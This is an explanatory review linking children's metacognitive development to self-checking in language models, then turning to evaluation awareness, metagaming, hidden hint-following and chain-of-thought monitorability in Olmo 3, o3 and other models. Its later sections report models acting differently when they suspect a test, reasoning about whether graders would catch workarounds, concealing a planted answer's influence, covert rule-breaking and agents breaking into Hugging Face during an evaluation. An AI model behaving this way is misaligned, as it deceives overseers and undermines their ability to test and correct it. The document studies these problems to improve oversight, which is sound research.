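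In a second experiment, 22 infants of the same age received a box they could not open. They could ask a parent to open it or reach for the other box. After a short delay, they were more likely to stay with a right choice and to switch after a wrong one. This behavior involves control as well as monitoring, and it resembles functional verification because it distinguishes right choices from wrong ones.

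A simpler explanation is that a strong memory of the toy's location makes an infant both choose correctly and search longer. If so, search time should fall after longer delays, as the memory fades. Goupil and Kouider argue against this explanation because they found no significant fall. However, with only 29 infants, the study could have missed a moderate one.

Researchers tested 55 infants aged 12 months, who looked towards a briefly shown face. The infants kept looking at the chosen side for longer when they were right, provided the face had been visible for long enough. Electrodes picked up a stronger brain signal after errors, similar to one found in adults, but it came about 400 milliseconds after the response, compared with about 100 in adults.

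Older children show more varied signs of monitoring. At 20 months they turn to a caregiver for help more often when a memory decision is hard, and at two and a half they ask for help more often after a wrong answer, according to *Two-year-olds' visual exploration of response options during memory decisions predicts metamemory monitoring*. In *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* (Beran, Decker and colleagues, 2012), children judged whether colours were more pink or more blue, and asked for help most often near the midpoint, where the judgement was hardest.

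Children seem to start saying "I don't know" later, but the age depends on how researchers ask. In one standard test, a child sees several toys and knows that one is in a box, but not which one. Earlier studies found that children up to about six often claim to know. In *Three-year-old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026) changed the test so that a partner who needed the answer asked the child for help.

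When the partner asked directly, three-year-olds admitted ignorance on 81% of trials in which they could not tell which toy it was, and on 2% of trials in which they had seen it clearly. The figures for five-year-olds were 61% and 6%. In another study, the experimenter who had hidden the toy asked the question, and three-year-olds admitted ignorance on 45% of the uncertain trials. Children may therefore find it easier to express what they do and don't know when the person asking really needs the answer. But Meyer and colleagues describe the evidence from their control studies as mixed, and in the first study they had taught the children beforehand that it was acceptable to admit uncertainty.

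Primary school children still monitor their own thinking imperfectly. In *Developmental Improvements and Persisting Difficulties in Children's Metacognitive Monitoring and Control Skills*, Bayard, van Loon and colleagues (2021) taught Japanese characters to 305 children in two groups, with average ages of 7.6 and 9.6. The children rated how sure they were that they would remember each character and chose which ones to restudy. After a test, they rated their answers and could withdraw them. The researchers repeated the experiment a year later with 274 of the children.

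The children became better at judging and withdrawing answers they had already given, but not at predicting what they would remember or choosing what to restudy. Their control remained poor, apparently because they were too optimistic about what they knew. A comparison with 144 children who took the test only once suggested that their judgements improved through development and their withdrawals through familiarity with the task.

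These studies do not establish that monitoring generally develops before control. Eighteen-month-olds already use a judgement about their choice to decide what to do next, while ten-year-olds can still fail to act well on their judgements. Within a single task, though, good control usually depends on some monitoring. This somewhat supports the comparison with models that notice errors before they correct them, but only because almost any learner must notice an error to correct it.

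Psychologists also try to separate monitoring from skill at the task. One measure, described in the metacognition survey by Liu and colleagues, is the ratio meta-d′ / d′, where d′ measures how well someone performs the task and meta-d′ measures how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. A similar ratio could help in comparing training checkpoints, since a model that improves at mathematics may recover from more errors without becoming better at monitoring.

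### Signs of a true stage transition

A steep rise in a score is not enough to establish a stage. In *Stagewise cognitive development* (1992), Van Der Maas and Molenaar took a stricter set of criteria from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that jump when conditions change smoothly. They explain the criteria further in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development* (1995). In their model of conservation, a child's behaviour X settles where:

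X³ − aX − b = 0

The values a and b depend on how misleading the glasses look and on the child's cognitive capacity. If a stays at 3 while b rises slowly from −3, the behaviour X stays in a low state until b reaches 2, where that state disappears and X jumps from −1 to 2. If b then falls, X stays in the high state until b reaches −2. Between b = −2 and b = 2 both states are stable, so the behaviour depends on its history as well as on present conditions, an effect called *hysteresis*.

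The theory gives eight signs of such a transition. The last column of the table lists possible ways to look for each sign in a model's training.

| Sign | Meaning | Possible test on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | Behaviour changes abruptly while conditions change smoothly | Save closely spaced checkpoints from one run |
| Bimodality | Scores form a low group and a high group | Compare many runs at the same step |
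| Inaccessibility | Behaviour between the two states is unstable | Start copies at a middling rate of checking and see whether they stay there |
| Hysteresis | The jumps up and down occur under different conditions | Slowly raise the reward for checking, then lower it |
| Divergence | Nearly identical starting points lead to different states | Train copies of one checkpoint under slightly different conditions |
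| Anomalous variance | Behaviour is unusually variable near the transition | Sample many attempts at each checkpoint |
| Divergence of linear response | A small disturbance has a large effect | Briefly train a copy on different text |
| Critical slowing down | Recovery from a disturbance takes longer | Count the steps the copy needs to recover |

Van der Maas and Molenaar consider a sudden jump and bimodality necessary but not sufficient, because smooth acceleration can also produce both. They consider the other signs stronger, and most convincing when several occur together.

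Researchers looking for sudden improvements gave 101 children, aged 6 to 10, a computer test of conservation in 11 sessions over seven months. Of the 31 children who used both the old and the new way of answering, 24 improved sharply between two sessions, within about three weeks. One child changed during a pause of about 30 seconds in the middle of a session. A step fitted the 24 children's scores much better than a straight line, but the researchers had selected these children for their sharp improvement and aligned their scores on it, which made a good fit more likely.

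Some children also used an unusual intermediate strategy, calling the amounts equal even when they were not. Children in transition used it in 15 of the 27 recorded cases, and seven of these children did so just before they began to answer correctly. Van der Maas and Molenaar tentatively count this as anomalous variance.

The evidence for hysteresis was weak. The researchers rolled a ball of clay into a sausage 10, 20, 40 and then 80 centimetres long, then shortened it in the same steps. At each length they asked whether the clay's weight had changed. Only 11 response patterns among 65 children showed hysteresis or a single jump, and 43 of the children answered every question correctly. The researchers called the result inconclusive and did not test for critical slowing down.

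### The same signs in neural networks

Researchers applied these criteria to neural networks long before language models. Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, tested small networks that learned to predict which way a balance scale would tip. They found no evidence of stage transitions and concluded that such networks could not reproduce the results from children.

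More recent networks show some of the signs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed language models with 14 to 410 million parameters through training, using ten random seeds for each size. Some abilities appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times, when a model learned the attention patterns the task required. Rosie Zhao and colleagues had already found that scores were bimodal across seeds.

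Small networks trained with a penalty on large weights also show evidence of hysteresis. In *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025), networks carried over from one penalty strength to the next lost their accuracy at a different point from networks trained from scratch at each strength. Near that point, only some of the networks trained from scratch found the accurate solution. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that similar barriers trap a network in a low-accuracy state until random variation in training frees it.

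*Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) reports critical slowing down after roughly the first hundred training steps. It measured how long the pattern of word types in generated text took to settle at different sampling temperatures. The recovery test in the table is different because it would disturb the training itself.

None of these experiments measured self-checking. Researchers would need to apply the tests to it carefully, because the toy model of reward and checking described earlier can produce two of the stronger signs without having two stable states. If checking has risen to 99.4% and the developer then penalizes it by as much as they used to reward it, the rate takes about 163 units of time to fall to 90%. A researcher could easily mistake this delay for hysteresis. To rule this out, they would have to hold the reward fixed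 and see whether high and low rates of checking both persist.

Slow recovery can mislead in the same way. The toy model needs about 68 units to recover when a disturbance cuts the rate of checking from 1% to 0.6%, but fewer than four after the same proportional cut from 50% to 30%. Recovery is slow before the steep rise only because checking is rare. More generally, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) cites the view that "phase transition" is a metaphor when applied to deep learning.

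### Direct comparisons of children and models

The studies that directly compare children with models are about language. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 versions of the small language model GPT-2 from different random seeds and tested them on 96 linguistic skills every 100 steps. The models tended to learn the skills in the same order. They then compared three of the skills with records of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to almost six years. Of the 48 models, 46 learned these skills in the same order as the children, first simple sentences, then questions, then relative clauses.

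Evanson and colleagues put the probability that 46 models would learn three skills in the same order as children by chance at about 10⁻³⁶. That calculation treats the models as independent, but they had the same architecture and training text and tended to learn in the same order as each other. If one shared order explains all the matches, the probability that it matches the children's by chance is one in six.

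The tests also differed, since the children had to produce a construction in everyday speech, while the models had to give a grammatical English sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. For the hardest skill, the models seemed to match the verb to the nearest noun, and they did no better than chance when this shortcut gave the wrong answer. They improved on easy and hard skills together from the start of training, but at different speeds.

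Newer work on vocabulary found a clearer difference. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed records of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to the power κ. If each new piece of experience always counted the same, κ would be 1. The estimates for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, a 10% increase in age multiplies the odds by about 2.7, compared with 1.1 if κ were 1.

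GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children had values of around 1. Children seem to get better at learning words as they grow, while these models do not. But the children's figures come from parents' reports, so part of the acceleration may reflect children getting better at speaking.

*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested whether the order in which models learn words helps predict when children learn them. The models' order did not improve on predictions from a word's frequency, concreteness and grammatical class. When children and models learn words in a similar order, these properties of the words may therefore be the reason.

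### Where the comparison breaks down

Infants act on their uncertainty long before they can talk about it. Language models may learn the words for doubt before they can monitor their own thinking, because they learn from text in which adults already express doubt. A model can therefore write "wait" before the word reliably marks an error. Probes suggest that models also carry information about truth that they do not express, but nobody has shown that they use it the way infants use their uncertainty.

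A model's stated confidence may also be a poor measure of self-monitoring. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. When one model was confident and another was not, the difference barely predicted which would do better, once the researchers adjusted for overall accuracy. The models seemed to judge how hard a question was for language models in general, not for themselves. This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that predictions track consistency before they track accuracy. The infant experiments avoid some of this problem by comparing right and wrong choices after the same delay.

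Training also has divisions that childhood lacks. Developers train a model first to predict text, then to imitate examples, and then to earn rewards, and the abrupt rise of "wait" in Olmo 3 came after they changed the training text. Children's brains mature as they learn, whereas a model normally keeps the same architecture throughout training. Goupil and Kouider attribute the infants' slow error signal to incomplete insulation of nerve fibres.

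*Knowing Ourselves Together* argues that other people may teach children much of their explicit metacognition. Fine-tuning on another model's reasoning is partly similar, because what the learner acquires depends on what the source knows. But the three-year-olds Meyer and colleagues studied did best when talking with someone who needed their answer, and a model fine-tuned this way doesn't have such a conversation.

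Similar learning curves therefore give little reason to think that children and models share a mechanism. Developmental psychology is more useful to AI researchers as a source of experiments. According to Science News, the children who learn best tend to express a variety of strategies, in gestures as well as words. It would be easy to test for a similar pattern in model checkpoints. Researchers could sample many attempts at the same problems from several training runs, before checking becomes common, and see whether the runs with the most varied methods later learn to check well.

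## What the timing of self-checking means for oversight

When a reasoning model receives an odd or harmful request, it may consider whether the request is a test. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*, and they call it *verbalised* when the model writes it down. It differs from self-checking because the model examines its situation rather than its work. But it appears in the same chains of thought, and researchers have tracked it through every stage of one model's training. It also matters for testing, because if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results are a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use.

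### Evaluation awareness through the stages of Olmo 3

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute measured how often open models mention that a prompt might be a test while answering safety benchmarks. The models did so in about 3% to 6% of responses, and in those responses they refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than in the rest. Even if this awareness caused the whole difference, it would raise a model's overall refusal rate by only about one percentage point at the top of both ranges (6% of 18 points).

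More surprisingly, Olmo 3.1 32B Think mentioned tests nearly twice as often as Olmo 3 32B Think. The two have the same base model and training data, and the newer version just had about three more weeks of RLVR.

In June 2026, researchers used Olmo's public checkpoints to find out where the behaviour comes from. They gave each checkpoint 444 prompts from five collections of harmful requests and sampled eight responses to each prompt. A judge model flagged every chain of thought that mentioned the possibility of a test.

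At the last of five pretraining checkpoints, only about 1.2% of the chains of thought included self-checking. The rate was high throughout SFT, though it fell slightly. It dropped sharply after DPO, then rose again during RLVR, by about 1.5 times on average. On Fortress, the collection with the most realistic prompts, the rate started lowest and rose by 2 to 2.5 times.

Just before SFT, the finished base model mentioned tests in about 15% of responses, far more often than the last pretraining checkpoint. Between the two, the Olmo team had put the model through midtraining and a further stage on long texts. A reader of the study ran its published code on the checkpoints from those stages and traced most of the increase to the long-text stage. Use of the word "wait" had increased sharply slightly earlier, in midtraining. Both increases came when the training text changed, before any training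 that rewarded right answers.

The individual points are imprecise because, when comparing the stages, the researchers put the effective sample at about 200 per point. The true rate behind a measured 15% could easily be 10% or 20%. The judge also flagged different kinds of remarks. Some are about whether a user is probing the model's limits, and one of these adds that the model should refuse even if this is a test. Such reasoning is less worrying than a model behaving well because it thinks its developers are watching.

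### What the examples explain

For SFT, the training data offer a simple explanation. 6,735 safety-related prompts occur in both the SFT and the DPO data. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SFT responses, and 21% of them mention a possible test. A model that imitates these responses will learn to mention possible tests too.

The drop during DPO is harder to explain, since 8% of the preferred responses mentioned a test, compared with only 1.6% of the rejected ones. The researchers suggest that the rate fell because 8% is still well below 21%, so the model saw many preferred responses without such remarks.

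But DPO learns from the difference between the two responses in a pair. Suppose that it could change only one thing, the probability that a response mentions a test, and that the preferred and rejected responses mention tests independently of each other. The best value for this probability is then given by:

logit(p) = logit(q) + [logit(a) − logit(b)] / β

Here q is the model's rate before DPO and p is its rate afterwards. The rates in the preferred and rejected responses are a and b, and logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)). The positive constant β controls how closely training holds the model to its starting point. With a at 8% and b at 1.6%, the bracketed term is +1.68, so the rate should rise whatever the value of β. If β were 5, a rate of 15% would rise to about 20%. The formula does not use the 21% rate in the SFT data.

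Something else must therefore have lowered the rate. DPO changes the probability of whole responses, so it may have made remarks about tests rarer by discouraging features that accompany them, such as a hesitant style. The datasets are also labelled for the 7B model, while the checkpoints came from the 32B model. Nobody outside the Allen Institute can look for a similar link in RLVR, because the institute has not released the model's attempts from that stage.

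### The same models under a stricter judge

Separate measurements cast doubt on the fall after DPO. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tested Olmo 3 models of two sizes on 1,000 prompts from MASK, an honesty dataset, and sampled three responses to each prompt. A judge scored each response from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (a strategy adapted to the test) and was told to choose the lower score when in doubt. The table gives the share of responses with any sign of awareness (a score of 1 or more) and with explicit awareness (2 or 3).

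| Stage | 7B: any sign | 7B: explicit | 32B: any sign | 32B: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| SFT | 3.7% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 0.2% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| RLVR (Think) | 3.2% | 0.2% | 6.1% | 0.1% |

The rise at SFT appears in both models, and the 32B model shows another at RLVR. The dip at DPO appears only in the 7B model, whereas the June study found it in the 32B model. Honesty questions and harmful requests may simply prompt different remarks.

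The counts for explicit awareness don't rise. The whole increase comes from responses that scored 1, which the judge's instructions define as weak or ambiguous. Only 2 to 16 responses out of 3,000 were explicit, which is too few to show a trend. Still, training may mainly have added vague remarks that a judge can read as awareness.

Heidari and colleagues also looked for the distinction inside the network. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, the model is told in one prompt that it is talking to a real user and in the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The probe already separated real conversations from benchmark questions in the base models. It separated them better after SFT, and its performance hardly changed after that. Real conversations also differ from benchmark questions in topic and style, so the probe may partly detect the type of text.

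Across prompts, the probe's reading barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 in all six models studied, including four outside the Olmo family. But when the researchers pushed the hidden states towards the evaluation side, Olmo's finished models mentioned tests more often. The network can therefore carry a signal that affects what it writes when amplified, but an overseer cannot reliably infer that signal from the text.

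### Reward without examples

Extra RLVR raised evaluation awareness in Olmo 3.1 without any new example text, and the same thing happened on a larger scale in OpenAI's commercial reasoning model o3. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes a part of o3's reinforcement learning that trained its capabilities and came before any safety training. On tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, the share of responses in which the model recognised such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no tests of that kind. On tests of engineering skill, the share stayed at zero.

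The researchers also tracked a broader behaviour they call *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about grading, reward or oversight that lies outside the scenario it has been given. Metagaming rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because in a scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming increased while reasoning length stayed about the same. This makes the rise better evidence than the raw counts of reflective words from DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

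Wording was again an unreliable guide. As training went on, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever or whatever might be judging it. The researchers had to read many transcripts by hand to notice this. A keyword search built on early checkpoints would have missed much of the later behaviour.

The rise may occur because a model needs some standard to check its work against, and reinforcement learning rewards meeting the grader's standard. On a mathematics problem with a reliable answer key, checking whether an answer is right and checking whether it will pass give the same result. The results differ on an impossible coding task, and o3, given such a task, considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround for the requirements. Rewarding right answers could strengthen both kinds of checking. This is a conjecture, since no study has traced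 self-checking and metagaming to a common source.

Other models show a similar trend. Verbalised awareness rose during the training of Claude Opus 4.5 and ended near the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though Anthropic had used a different training procedure. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, quotes this finding from Anthropic's documentation in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

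Later alignment training did not reliably remove metagaming from o3. Between the end of capabilities training and the released model, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% on the impossible coding task, and it rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in a scenario where a high score would block the model's deployment. In the log scenario, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, while the share of responses in which the model misbehaved fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether these drops meant that o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

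### Whether models act on it

The June study of Olmo 3 also examined whether awareness changes behaviour. Simply comparing refusal rates would be misleading, because some requests make both suspicion and refusal more likely. Suppose a model refuses one request 90% of the time and mentions a test in 20% of its responses, while it refuses another 30% of the time and mentions a test in 2%. Even if mentioning a test has no effect on refusal for either request, the model will refuse in about 85% of the pooled responses that mention a test and 57% of the others.

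The researchers therefore took Fortress questions that had produced both kinds of response and compared refusals within each question. The gap in refusals varied widely between checkpoints. It seemed to grow during RLVR but showed no clear trend during SFT. Even within one question, a model that already leans towards refusing may mention a test as one more reason to refuse, so the mention could be an effect of that leaning rather than its cause.

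Editing the reasoning gives a cleaner test. Another group added statements of awareness to chains of thought that lacked them, removed them from chains that had them, and let eight open-weight reasoning models continue from the edited text. The models' answers changed only slightly. This suggests that written awareness has little direct effect in such models, but the test doesn't show what awareness does when a model doesn't write it down.

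*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that the purpose a model attributes to a test matters more than whether it is being tested. The study compared six models, acting as agents, in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. In the tests, the agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks and had to decide how to respond. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, whereas models that behave well only under observation would be expected to do better in the tests. The gap was largest in the models that most often wrote down a wrong idea of what the test was for.

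Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling them that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective raised their success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it. Counting how often models mention tests would not have revealed the main cause.

In a quick experiment from the same month, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% with an added first line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This result may agree with Hsu and Arnesen's, despite appearing to contradict it, because the added line reveals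 the objective as well as the fact of a test. It comes from a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

Training against bad behaviour can increase a model's awareness of being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, OpenAI and Apollo Research report a method that cut covert rule-breaking by o3 from 13.0% to 0.4% across 26 tests. Verbalised awareness rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, and the researchers think this probably explains part of the improvement. If awareness affected only the responses that mention it, it could account for at most 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points. The rest would have to come from better behaviour or from awareness that the model didn't write down, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

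### Following a planted answer

Hint tests measure whether a model's reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. Dhoot ran one on four stages of Olmo 3, using 100 multiple-choice questions that the base model could usually answer correctly. Each question came with metadata that named a wrong option as the answer. Dhoot sampled 20 responses per question at each stage and recorded how often the model chose that option. When it did, a judge decided whether the chain of thought concealed the hint's influence.

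| Stage | How often the model followed the hint | How often it then concealed this |
|---|---|---|
| Base | About 1 response in 10 | Highest of the four |
| SFT | Nearly twice as often, the highest | 43%, the lowest |
| DPO | Slightly less often than after SFT | Over half |
| RLVR | Least often | About the same as after DPO |

The base model's high concealment is mostly a side effect of how it writes. In 85% of the cases, its text ran for tens of thousands of characters, often repeating the question without discussing the hint. In others, it answered without any reasoning or gave its reasoning only after the answer.

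After SFT, in about half of the cases where the model followed the hint, it worked out the right answer, said that the hint disagreed, and then gave the planted answer anyway. A count of reflective words would score this as good checking, but an overseer could see what had gone wrong. After DPO, this open self-doubt disappeared. The model tended to alter a number or drop a minus sign without comment, or to reinterpret the question, until its working led to the planted answer.

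The loss of open doubt might also explain why mentions of tests became rarer after DPO in the June study. If DPO favours a confident style, it could discourage all written hesitation, including the useful kinds. A researcher could check this by measuring how often "wait", mentions of tests and admitted use of hints appear in the output of the same DPO checkpoint.

Hidden influence was rarer overall in the finished model than in the SFT model, but harder to detect when it occurred, so the finished model is not simply less transparent. After SFT, the model followed the hint in nearly one in five responses and concealed it in 43% of those, or roughly 8% of all responses. The finished model follows the hint less often than the base model does, so even if it conceals the hint in slightly more than half of these cases, the total is only about 5%. Dhoot studied a single model family with one kind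 of hint and describes the result as a proof of concept.

### Whether written doubt helps an overseer

Many developers use a second language model as a monitor, which reads an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues argued that written reasoning gives such monitors an unusual opportunity, because on a hard task a model has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and a monitor can therefore read part of what it is doing. They also warned that further training or new kinds of model could take this opportunity away.

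Hint experiments support the first part of the argument. In earlier work on eleven finished models, Dhoot confirmed a finding by Emmons and colleagues that models readily follow a simple hint, but have to write out the calculation when using the hint requires one. The text should therefore be most informative to a monitor on tasks that the model can't do without writing out its reasoning.

Visible doubt can also help a monitor decide which passages to read first. In Kou and colleagues' test of the Olmo 3 base model, "wait" was more than twice as likely after an error as after correct work. At those rates, if one partial solution in ten contains an error, the chance of an error is about 7% when "wait" doesn't follow and about 21% when it does, so nearly four out of five warnings would be false.

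These figures concern honest mistakes in arithmetic. Overseers are often more interested in conduct, such as whether an agent bypassed a restriction. A model that readily checks its arithmetic may never check a decision like that. No study described here tests whether one kind of checking predicts the other.

There are also reasons to distrust the text itself. Many written reflections change nothing, and some models can change their answers without writing anything, so whether a model writes a check doesn't settle what it did. Timing is another reason, because if models learn much of their written doubt from example text, later examples or a later DPO stage can remove the doubt without removing whatever it used to reveal.

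In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints, which label the kind of data a variable holds, more often to Python code written in a test than to code written in ordinary use. They then resampled the reasoning until their detector found no mention of a test. One model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65.3 points more often. Type hints are harmless, and the researchers had trained the models to behave this way, so the experiment doesn't show how often such differences arise without deliberate training. It does show that a model can behave differently in a test even when the detector finds no mention of the test in its chain of thought.

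The most recent evidence on frontier models is discouraging. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models before release. In the paper, an agent is monitorable to the extent that an overseer can catch it when it does something undesirable. Many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

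Developers have therefore stopped relying on any one method. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) treats evaluation awareness as part of the problem of external validity, or whether results hold outside the test. The company combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

### What testers can do differently

Testers can look for rare behaviours in the base model, before reinforcement learning makes them common. Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected far more often when it continued another model's reasoning, so prompts can reveal an ability that testers would miss in normal use. Ordinary sampling is slow because a tester needs about 3,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand.

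Base models are hard to test, however. Dhoot had to present the questions as a document of worked solutions with three examples, and the cases that counted as concealment were still mostly runaway text. A strong cue can also produce the behaviour it is meant to detect, so each test needs a version with the cue but nothing to find. Testing a base model also can't show how much reward will later increase a behaviour. At the start of the training that OpenAI studied, o3 recognised alignment tests in 2% of responses, and nobody could have predicted the later rise to 20.6% from that figure alone.

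Developers should also check the fine-tuning data for reflective patterns, including remarks about tests, before they train on it. The 21% rate in the SFT responses would have been an early warning for Olmo 3. Even in a set of 2.3 million examples, a random sample of about 10,000 is enough to measure a rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points. Finding and removing every case takes much more work, because a judge has to read the whole set. Outsiders can do neither unless the developer publishes the data, and few developers do.

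The data can also mislead. For DPO, they suggested a change in the wrong direction, and they gave no basis for predicting the doubling between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, which came from more training on the same problems. Removing the remarks could even make oversight harder, because a model might still respond to signs of a test, as in Montoya and colleagues' experiment, without the remark that would have alerted an overseer. After filtering, developers should compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in ordinary use instead of counting the remaining remarks.

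Testing only the finished model doesn't show how its behavior changed during training. In the June study, Olmo 3 showed little evaluation awareness just after DPO, but much more one stage earlier and one stage later. Harm can also occur before there is a finished model to test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside testers to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

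Each additional checkpoint requires running all the tests again. Ten checkpoints in the June study's design require more than 35,000 responses, which most laboratories can afford. The checkpoints also have to be close together where the behaviour changes. cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* repeats the first 100 steps of Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning and provides five checkpoints from them, so that researchers can see how mentions of tests develop over those steps.

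Repeating a run with other random seeds takes far more compute because the training has to be repeated. Developers could do this with small models, or branch several short runs from one checkpoint of a large one. A few repetitions may still miss a behaviour that depends on chance. If it develops in one run out of five, it will be absent from all of three runs about half the time. Tests of checkpoints also don't reveal anything about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where it uses the model.

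At every checkpoint, tests should measure changes in a model's answers rather than in its wording. For self-checking, this means testing functional verification on matched pieces of work with and without an error. This method requires reference answers and twice as many prompts, but a model can't do well on it just by writing "wait" more often. Similarly, when a coding agent runs fewer tests, only the success of its repairs can show whether it has become more skilful or more careless.

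This measure also misses doubts that change nothing yet but may matter after more training. It works badly for conduct, where there is often no single right answer. It also doesn't always show why an answer changed. The SFT version of Olmo 3 sometimes reached the right answer and then switched to a planted one, so testers still have to read some of the reasoning.

The equivalent for evaluation awareness is to compare what a model does in tests with what it does in real use. One way is deployment simulation, in which OpenAI replays the beginnings of real conversations and lets a new model continue them. The realistic context seems to make models much less likely to suspect a test. Once the infrastructure is built, testing each new model takes less manual work than it would with hand-written tests. But the method can't represent uses that don't exist yet, and it only finds problems above a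 certain frequency in current traffic. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 conversations, about 300,000 simulated conversations are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Developers should repeat their safety tests after any long extension of reinforcement learning, even if the data and the reward stay the same. Olmo 3.1 became nearly twice as likely to mention a test after only about three more weeks of training. Developers should also repeat the tests after alignment training, since o3's metagaming more than doubled in one scenario between the end of its capabilities training and its release. Each repetition takes computing time and may delay a release, so a developer might begin with the tests in which models have already shown awareness of being tested.

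If a model's refusal rate rises when a test is repeated after more training, the model may have become safer, or it may have become better at recognising the test. Hsu and Arnesen's experiment suggests an easy check: testers can run the same scenarios with the objective left unstated, stated correctly and stated wrongly. If the score varies greatly between versions, it reflects the model's guess about the purpose of the test more than how the model will behave in use.
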